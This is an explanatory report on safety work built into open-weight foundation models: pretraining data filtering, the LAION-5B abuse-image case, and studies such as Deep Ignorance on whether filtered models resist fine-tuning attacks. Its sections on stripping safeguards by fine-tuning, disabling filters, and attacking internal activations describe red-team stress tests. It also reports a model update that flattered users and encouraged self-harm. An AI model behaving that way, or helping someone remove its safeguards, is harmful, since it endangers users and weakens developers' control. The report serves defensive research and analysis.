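# Model-level safety for open-weight foundation models: data preparation, human feedback and the responsibility of downstream developers

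## What is model-level safety, and what changes when the weights are public?

Model-level safety is AI safety work that shapes the model itself rather than the product around it. The developer chooses and cleans the text the model learns from, and later trains it on people's judgments of its answers, so that the model lacks some dangerous knowledge or refuses some requests. Companies that run their own models often also put checks around them, such as a filter that blocks harmful questions.

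An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The prominent ones are foundation models, general-purpose models trained on broad data, which others adapt to particular uses. Once a company publishes such a model, other people can run it on their own machines and change it as they like. They can also keep or remove the checks around it, so the company can rely only on the safety work it did on the model itself before release.

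### How a model comes to exist

Suppose a small software firm that sells to medical clinics wants a tool that turns a doctor's dictation into an orderly record of the visit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the firm downloads a model that somebody else has trained.

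A developer who downloads an open-weight model mainly gets a very large file of numbers, the weights. A language model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. The network takes in a prompt as numbers, and its last layer outputs a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. In training, software compares that prediction with the token that actually followed. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the usual penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The software then works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the penalty, and makes it. After training, the model's grammar, its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain requests are all stored in the same list of numbers, with no separate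 section for the safety training.

Developers do this in stages. They first collect text, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and some harmful material. In pretraining, the largest stage, the model learns to predict this text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. It produces a "base model" that can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant. Towards the end of pretraining, many developers switch to a smaller selection of better text, such as textbooks and well-written code, in a phase called midtraining or annealing.

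Post-training turns the base model into one that follows instructions and a content policy. The developer trains it on example answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human feedback (people's ratings or rankings) or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Post-training has become more important. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the autumn of 2026, is the older Kimi K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task, according to the Kimi announcement.

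The clinic's firm then fine-tunes the model, which means it trains the downloaded weights a little further, here on a few thousand sample visit notes. Fine-tuning repeats the same steps as the earlier training (compare, penalise, adjust) and can change any weight, including those the refusals depend on.

Several parties may stand between the company that trained the model and the patient whose visit it summarises. The upstream developer trains and releases the foundation model. A fine-tuner, perhaps a university group, adapts it to medical language and republishes it. Some hosts, such as the model-sharing website Hugging Face, store and distribute copies; others run the model on their own servers and rent access to it. The clinic's firm is the product builder. Fine-tuners and product builders are both downstream developers, and here the firm is both. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026)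 observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such chains often run across jurisdictions, that a single participant can introduce harmful behaviour, and that longer chains make it harder to say who is responsible for a harm.

### Open weights, closed recipe

The firm now has the weights, but it probably cannot find out what data and code were used to produce them. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the parameters but not the training data or training code. A fully open release includes all three and places no restrictions on their use. Some releases fall between these two types. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, came with its data and code, but its licence rules out some uses. Meta's Llama models came with a restrictive licence and only the code needed to run them.

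Full openness is rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. One exception outside that group is a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers, releasing the weights, the data and the training code.

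The difference matters for safety because the clinic's firm could use the training data to check whether the upstream developer really left out instructions for making nerve agents, or whether the medical text was ten years old. With only the weights, it has to guess from testing the model.

### Two places to put a safeguard

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (September 2024) defines two levels of safety for developers who build products on Llama. Model-level safety covers data preparation and processing, as well as "human feedback or alignment practices for safety", in both the foundation model and its fine-tuned versions. (Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.) System-level safety covers the protections that depend most on the setting and on how people use the product. Meta leaves these to developers who want safeguards for their own use case.

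In the clinic's case, the upstream developer works at the model level when it removes poison recipes from the pretraining text, and so does the firm when it trains the model never to fill in a dose that the doctor did not mention. Adding a program that checks every dose in the finished note against a drug database is a system-level measure. As a rough test, a measure is model-level if copying the weights to another machine copies the measure too. This is true of the trained behavior but not of the drug checker.

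The guide is now a historical starting point. It accompanied Llama 3.2, whose largest model had 90 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion. It was also written for readers who want a safe product. Meta described safety as a set of layers, in which product builders assess the risks of their own use and add suitable protections. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it will add none. The guide's definitions still hold, because they only describe where a measure is applied, but its division of labour fails, at least for the most harmful uses.

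### What publication takes out of the developer's hands

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI published that model's weights later the same year, and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the first. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision.

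Hosts can reduce this problem somewhat. If Hugging Face deletes a model, casual users will have trouble finding it, and Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier. Deletion does little to stop anyone who already has a copy. Fixes don't reliably reach users either. The clinic's firm has to learn that a fix exists and decide to install it, and it may then have to repeat the fine-tuning it did on the old weights.

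The upstream developer also cannot see what happens to the model. A company that offers its model only through an API, which lets customers send requests to the company's servers, can ask customers who they are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Tse and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after releasing the weights, and cannot trace a particular misuse to its source. When the clinic's firm runs the model in a locked room, the developer does not learn that the firm exists.

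A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and many users will find it useful, but whoever runs the model can switch it off. Casper and colleagues call disabling such external tools "trivial" for anyone who has the model. Users may have harmless reasons to do so. For example, a firm that provides the model to a clinic might well remove a filter that blocks all discussion of overdoses, because it would get in the way of the clinic's work.

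Developers therefore have to rely more on safeguards in the weights, which come with every copy but can be edited by the recipient. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this harder. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training or editing needed to remove a safeguard from the weights. For the largest models, the cost of hardware also gives some protection. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning a frontier model takes enough computing power and expertise to confine this danger mostly to well-resourced actors. But they add that one actor who strips the safeguards can republish the modified model, so others don't have to remove them themselves.

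### Why developers publish weights anyway

Some of the properties that make open models harder to keep safe also give the clinic's firm good reasons to want one. Patient records never leave the building, because the developer cannot see how anyone uses the model. The firm can train the model on its own notes because the weights are editable, and no supplier can withdraw the version it depends on. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives lower prices and control over proprietary data as the main attractions for businesses.

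Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open weights into four groups: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and broader distribution of power over the technology. The research benefit is the easiest to document. Some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the parameters. Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, let independent researchers carry out safety studies on a system close to the frontier. Open models also reach people whom a large company might never serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease offline on a phone.

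Wide adoption is itself a benefit to a model's developer. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, and the research firm SlashData found that 79% of the developers they surveyed used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights. These figures slightly overstate the success of open models. OpenRouter's ranking covers only its own traffic, and in the Mozilla survey, projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than projects with closed ones, a gap that Mozilla attributes to poor tooling.

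Whether the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the added risk depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues think they may for models too weak to be dangerous, and say that for other models the answer depends on the decision-maker's risk tolerance. Some developers widen access in steps before publishing the weights, which delays publication but doesn't make it reversible.

### Who publishes strong models in late 2026

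Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In September 2026 Hedlin listed GLM 5.3 (from Z.AI), Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (from Alibaba). Moonshot has since put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November. On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, now the strongest American open-weight model.

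Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier in days. For each release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. By December 3, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached Kimi's score. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be longer.

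It is less clear that the gap between open and closed models is closing overall. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B trailed by only 71 days in 2024, DeepSeek R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95, with no steady trend. The gap appears to have narrowed in offensive computer security, where the stakes of release are higher. The British government's AI Security Institute found leading open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 at the upper end of the 4-to-7-month range, before the K3.1 Pro weights were public. If these lags hold, a dangerous skill that first appears in a closed model will be available in a downloadable one within about half a year.

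The clinic's firm will probably run something smaller than any of these. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten index points below the top score, and the best that fits on one graphics chip is twenty-three points below it.

Moonshot's release is also a current case of model-level safety, and the distinction between knowledge and propensity is central to it. Knowledge is the information a model has learned, such as how a certain kind of software flaw works or which two drugs interact badly. Propensity is how the model tends to respond to a request, for instance by answering, refusing or warning.

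Moonshot tried to limit what K3.1 Pro knows by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training, so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older K3 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed less than 10 points of a 57-point gain over K3. This may be partly because K3.1 Pro is a post-trained K3, so the cuts came too late to change what K3 had learned in pretraining. It may also be hard to remove skills for attacking software because they are closely entangled with skills for defending it. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering data can limit skills this entangled.

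## What do developers routinely remove from pretraining data?

Most of what developers remove before pretraining is duplicate text, spam, navigation menus and pages made up of symbols. They remove it mainly because cleaner text makes a more capable model. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports that a small test model kept improving as the team added cleaning steps. Some of these steps also reduce harm, though often as a side effect. Moonshot, by contrast, removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data to address one particular danger.

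The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published the data and much of the cleaning software for its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can check the work. About three quarters of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The institute's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives a count for each step in preparing those pages.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
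| After simple rules (spam and adult sites, length, symbols, repetition, language) | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reached the model.

### Choosing sources and extracting text

Excluding a whole website takes the least work of any safeguard, because nobody has to check its pages. For Llama 2, Meta used publicly available text and nothing from its own products, and it excluded certain sites that held a lot of personal information about private individuals. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) does not name the sites. Meta excluded more for Llama 3. The data section of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists sites with a lot of personal information, adult sites, and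 sites "ranked as harmful according to a variety of Meta safety standards", but it names neither the sites nor the standards.

Later steps cannot supply what the chosen sources lack. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated that 51% of the pages in C4, an older cleaned extract of Common Crawl, sat on American servers. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, though a server's location is only a rough guide to where the writer lives. The imbalance between languages is larger. Touvron and colleagues put Llama 2's corpus at 89.7% English and 0.09% Portuguese, so a clinic in Lisbon would have had good reason to pick another model. Llama 3's training mix was 8% multilingual text. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute kept only web pages that its language detector classified as English.

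A web page's code mixes the article with menus, cookie warnings and advertisements. Developers remove these with a parser, a program that extracts the article, ideally without losing anything useful. Meta wrote its own parser for Llama 3 and kept the hidden descriptions attached to images, because many sites display a formula as a picture and put the mathematics in the description. PDFs are harder to parse. The Allen Institute read them with a text-recognition model and dropped any document in which the model failed on more than one page in 250.

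Extraction recovers the words on a page without checking whether they are correct. For example, C4 contains old foreign patents that software scanned, with the usual scanning errors, and then translated into English. Nothing in the resulting text distinguishes a wrong digit from a correct one.

### Duplicates

Web data contains many duplicate texts, and each copy gives the model another chance to memorise the text. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that researchers have traced models' vulnerability to privacy attacks, which try to extract personal details from a model, to personal data duplicated in the corpus.

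Exact copies are easy to find. The software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Near-copies, such as one news story under two different site headers, usually call for a method named MinHash. It treats each document as a set of short overlapping runs of words, and defines the similarity of documents *A* and *B* as the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either:

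*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Comparing every pair among billions of documents this way would take far too long, so the software assigns a random number to every run of words and records only the smallest number in each document. The probability that *A* and *B* have the same smallest number is *J*(*A*, *B*). If the software repeats this with a hundred different random assignments and two documents agree on 80 of them, they are about 80% similar. It can then look for matches among these short lists of numbers instead of the full texts. Finally, the Allen Institute cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (a short paragraph) from its web pages, keeping at least one copy of each.

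Duplicates remain when developers combine datasets that other people have cleaned separately. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a small model for phones, used several public collections, three of them derived from Common Crawl. Another round of deduplication across all sources removed 11.6% of the tokens. Deduplication can also remove too much. Meta deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents, and its staff found that this removed good text along with cookie warnings. They kept the rule because models trained on the result scored much better.

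Deduplication does not remove a sensitive document that appears only once. Developers also deliberately reintroduce some repetition by training the model on the best text several times, with a limit of roughly four to seven repeats for Olmo 3.

### Quality scores

After deduplication, developers rank the remaining pages by quality, usually with a classifier, a small model trained on good and bad examples that scores each page by how closely it resembles the good ones. Meta trained one of its Llama 3 classifiers to find pages that Wikipedia might cite, and others to reproduce Llama 2's quality ratings. The Allen Institute used questions and answers from chat and explanation datasets as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones. It then sorted its pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, and drew more heavily on the higher bands.

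Quality classifiers filter out incoherent text but let much hateful text through. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, rebuilt two of these classifiers and ran them on web sentences that mentioned named people. They counted a sentence as harmful if any of several word lists or toxicity classifiers flagged it. The classifier trained on pages recommended by Reddit users kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the harmful ones. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the harmful ones. Harmful sentences therefore made up a slightly larger share of the text after filtering with either classifier. A clearly written chemistry paper on nerve agents would probably also score well, so developers worried about weapons knowledge need separate filters for it.

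### Personal information

Developers usually remove personal information by pattern matching. For example, a program can recognise email addresses by their form and replace them with placeholders, which *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists as a common practice. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) reports that the public release of FineWeb, a large web corpus, masks email addresses this way. Pattern matching misses personal information that has no fixed form, such as a blog post about a neighbour who lost her job after a cancer diagnosis.

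The Allen Institute tried to account for context when it filtered its academic PDFs for sensitive details. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper was meant for the public. The institute used one language model to check the first page of each document for sensitive details, and a smaller one to identify the type of document from its first 5,000 characters. Rules based on both results removed 4.9% of the collection. Because this process covered only the start of each document, it could miss sensitive details on later pages, such as a patient's name in a published report.

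Automatic tools can miss a large amount of personal data. The makers of CommonPool, a public dataset of images and captions, used software to blur faces, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the dataset, estimates that 100 million images of real faces remained unblurred. The audit also found credit card numbers and birth certificates.

### Adult and toxic material

To remove pornography, developers start with lists of web addresses to block. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that one list, which schools use to control internet access, had about 3.7 million adult entries in 2022. New sites appear faster than any list can grow, so Meta also counted "dirty words" on each page for Llama 3. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the model's Chinese developers combined blocked sites and blocked words with two classifiers,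 one for pornography and one for toxicity.

Meta excluded sites heavy in personal information from Llama 2's pretraining data but otherwise left the text as it was. Touvron and colleagues give three reasons: a model that has seen hate speech can help to detect it, heavy filtering can erase some groups of people from the data, and a model trained on unfiltered text seemed to need fewer examples in later safety training. They also warn developers not to deploy the base model without significant safety tuning.

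Meta measured how much toxic text remained in its corpus. It ran a toxicity classifier on each line of English text in a tenth of the corpus, then averaged the line scores for each document. About 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or higher, which would amount to nearly 4 billion tokens across the full corpus if those documents were of average length. Averaging also hides a single toxic paragraph in a long, otherwise civil document.

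Meta checked demographic balance by counting words. Of the documents containing "she", "he" or "they" pronouns, 51% contained a form of "he" and 28% a form of "she". Of the documents that named a nationality, 69% mentioned "American". These counts don't measure how the text describes each group.

### The LAION-5B case

Images of child sexual abuse are illegal to possess, so a developer cannot collect examples to train a filter in the ordinary way. Child-protection organisations maintain a list of fingerprints of known images, which is the main tool for filtering them out. LAION-5B shows the risk of relying on other filters.

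LAION, a German nonprofit, published a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web after filtering it for child sexual abuse material. Developers downloaded the images and trained on them, and parts of the collection went into Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset, as well as new ones that outside parties then verified. The researchers matched image fingerprints, including a kind designed to survive small edits, so they did not look at the images themselves. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

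LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It had compared the dataset's links with more than 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, plus Thiel's own, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had found to be live (LAION, 2024). LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only images that those organisations already knew about. LAION also removed links to ordinary photographs of children after Human Rights Watch (2024) found Australian and Brazilian children in the dataset. It dropped about 65 million other items that a classifier and a keyword filter had both flagged. LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough and advised other dataset builders to obtain fingerprint lists.

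Cleaning the dataset could not change models already trained on the old version. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that a dataset is hard to clean or withdraw when no central authority hosts it, which is also true of published weights. The images' effect on the models is less clear. Live links made up 0.000017% of the dataset, but the Stanford group thought the images probably made image generators more able to produce harmful pictures (Fortune, 2023). The group also identified a separate harm to the real victims, some of whom appeared repeatedly.

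### What filters remove by mistake

C4's developers deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, one of which was "sex". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. In a hand-checked sample of 50 pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

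The same list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up only 0.07% of the corpus. The researchers did not check how many of the removed pages in each dialect were harmless, so the removal rates are not error rates. The dialect labels came from a model trained on tweets, which may misjudge longer texts, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

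Like older word lists, newer filtering tools treat groups unevenly. In tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the gap reflects what the sentences were about, since the Western women whom filters removed most often were pornographic actors. Results also depend heavily on the choice of tool, as another classifier flagged only 36% of what the Dolma classifier flagged as harmful.

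*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on sentences that at least one of them had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 99% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while two toxicity classifiers flagged 8% and 0.4% of the same sentences. By contrast, a list of slurs flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people slightly less often than those that mentioned cisgender people.

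Two students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. This is not a general false-positive rate, because the researchers had picked sentences on which the systems tended to disagree, and two people are a small panel. In one example that would matter to the clinic's firm, the Dolma classifier flagged a harmless description of how a doctor examines a wart.

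The filters also let harmful text through. Among about 257,000 sentences that all four filters had passed, a separate safety model marked 2,948 as hateful, toxic or otherwise demeaning. That model also makes mistakes, so the count is approximate. About two thirds of the flags that Meta's safety model, Llama Guard, produced on the same sentences were for privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters was built to find.

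Filtering is harder in languages other than English because the tools that identify a page's language work best on English. Meta responded by using separate rules and quality classifiers for other languages in Llama 3, but gives no error rates for them in the paper's data section.

### What developers disclose about their data

LAION's failure was discovered because anyone could inspect the dataset, but outsiders can rarely inspect the training data of a prominent language model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern how they acquire and process data and what it contains. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), found that the average score had fallen from 58 to about 41 in a year, and that training data was among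 the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

Publishing weights makes little difference to disclosure among the best-known developers. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95 and shared its data practices in detail, but the three most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, averaged 30. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, which puts Meta level with DeepSeek. On this evidence, the Chinese companies are not much more secretive than their closest American counterpart. A company's type of customer predicts disclosure better than its country does. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for openness about data, computing power and other inputs.

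Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the index has no scores for Moonshot or Z.AI, and that its score for OpenAI is based on o3, a closed model, rather than gpt-oss.

Developers' own reports vary more than the scores suggest. Stranisci and Hardmeier searched 55 of them for any account of how harmful text had been filtered out. They found none in the reports on DeepSeek-V3, Amazon's Nova or the French model Mixtral. Google's report on Gemma, an open-weight family, had a sentence or two about heuristics and classifiers. The reports on InternLM2 and Alibaba's early Qwen models, both from Chinese developers, were more specific. Overall, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers disclosed less about their filters than they had a few years before.

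## Does leaving out dangerous subjects keep a model ignorant of them?

Leaving a dangerous subject out of the pretraining text keeps a model largely ignorant of it, at least in the small models tested so far. This ignorance survives more retraining than safeguards added after pretraining do, but anyone with the right training text can still undo it cheaply.

Ordinary quality filters don't keep dangerous subjects out of training data, so a developer needs a filter made for the subject. OpenAI used one to remove weapons-related material from the pretraining data of gpt-oss, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have also mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that no developer who mentioned such filtering had given precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it judged the result.

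In August 2025, Anthropic published a separate experiment in which researchers used classifiers to find and remove unwanted documents before pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites it as evidence that this method can suppress knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance* looks more closely at what happens when somebody tries to teach a model the missing subject, which is the question that matters for open weights.

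### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

*Deep Ignorance* comes from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter to remove text related to biological weapons from training data, trained language models from scratch with and without the filter, and published the models. They used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on virology and laboratory methods, as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote the questions to be related to weapons but harmless in themselves. The test's makers had also assembled 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics and 66,360 on other biology, which gave O'Brien's team examples of what to remove and what to keep.

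The first stage of the filter checks documents against a list of technical terms. To build the list, a language model extracted terms from 15,231 of the weapons-related papers, then removed those unrelated to biological risk. The researchers also removed terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The rest, more than nine in ten, went straight into the training data.

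In the second stage, a classifier estimates how likely each passage in the flagged documents is to contain the unwanted knowledge. It should let through harmless text that mentions pathogens, such as advice to cover one's cough. The researchers set the threshold at about 1%, so they kept a document only if it looked almost certainly harmless.

The researchers combined the filtering stages in several ways. The "strong filter" used the word list alone and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The "weak filter" also used the word list alone in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Building both stages and running them on all the data would have added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

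Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice to reach that total.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the four options together, and they compared the probabilities it gave to each answer separately.

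| Filter in pretraining, then midtraining | Weapons-related questions, options shown | Weapons-related questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list, word list ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, both stages ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages, both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden, but stayed about ten points above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The choice of filter made little difference to either score.

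Even the unfiltered model knew little. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it could score above 50% on the full test, and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 65% on the questions where the unfiltered model scored 43%. The experiment shows that a filter can keep a weak model's score at chance, but not how much a strong model would still learn from the documents the filter misses.

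General ability hardly changed. Separate tests of school and college biology also showed only minor effects. The biology score excludes virology and medical genetics because both overlap with the filter's target, so it does not measure the loss in the fields closest to the removed material.

### Further training, hostile and ordinary

To attack the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on the 24,453 weapons-related papers, the kind of text the filter had removed. Two passes through the papers took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted the attack for the whole run, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining.

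The researchers had more success with one other kind of attack, which left the weights unchanged and disturbed the model's internal signals while it was answering. This raised scores surprisingly well when the model could see the answer options, but failed when it could not.

The result for harmless fine-tuning matters more to most downstream developers. When the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions did not change. Circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal signals on a chosen subject, quickly stopped working under the same training. If this holds for other harmless text, the clinic's firm could train a filtered model on its visit notes without accidentally bringing back the removed virology.

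### Two things that did not work

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone else supplies. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of one weapons-related paper. When the filtered models received the summary along with the question, they answered well, much as the unfiltered model did. A model connected to a search engine can similarly look up what it never learned.

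The researchers point out that a person with the same search engine could find the same page, so the model adds less in such cases. That is true of looking up a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model explains a difficult paper or combines several. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

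The other failure was an attempt to teach the models falsehoods rather than only keep them ignorant. The researchers had a language model rewrite the weapons-related papers in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced most of the content with jumbled school biology. The researchers then mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data.

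The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on the weapons-related questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-themed text made the models better at guessing on biology tests, even though its facts were wrong. The team also rewrote each paper separately, so the falsehoods did not form a consistent picture for a model to learn.

### Removing words instead of documents

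A document filter has to keep or discard a whole news story about a drought, even if only one sentence in it is about food poisoning. If the story is kept, a model can still learn from that sentence, because models can learn from short passages in otherwise unrelated text. Rathi and Radford therefore removed single tokens rather than whole documents. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

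The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and wanted the models to retain biology, a neighbouring subject. They chose medicine because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show measurable dangerous skills.

Rathi and Radford multiply each token's usual penalty by a switch before adding the penalties up:

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to token *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 if the token is medical and 1 if it is not. When *m*ₜ is 0, a wrong prediction adds nothing to the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict that token. In the milder version, the model still reads medical tokens when it predicts the tokens after them. The stricter version, "removal", also replaces medical tokens with a blank marker.

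The hard part is deciding which words are medical. "Virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, and in "insert the catheter" the whole phrase conveys the medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford first labelled a sample of text with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of content. They found about 600 medical features in one of Google's Gemma models. They counted a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and the label could then spread to neighbouring words. They then trained a small classifier on these labels so that processing the full corpus would take little compute. The classifier reads each sentence in both directions, and it disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens.

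Removing words worked better than removing documents because, for the same loss of medical ability, models trained with the word filter knew more biology. The largest models scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, but they did only slightly worse in biology and showed no loss in other sciences or the humanities.

The effect also grew with model size, because filtered models improve more slowly at medicine than unfiltered ones as they grow. Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with word removal was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

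No one knows whether this trend continues at the scale of current models. Kimi K3 has roughly 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which are larger than Rathi and Radford's. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model may learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few a user supplies.

Filtering by word also depends on good labels. When the researchers randomly flipped even a small number of labels, the filter became considerably weaker. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this makes the model worse overall.

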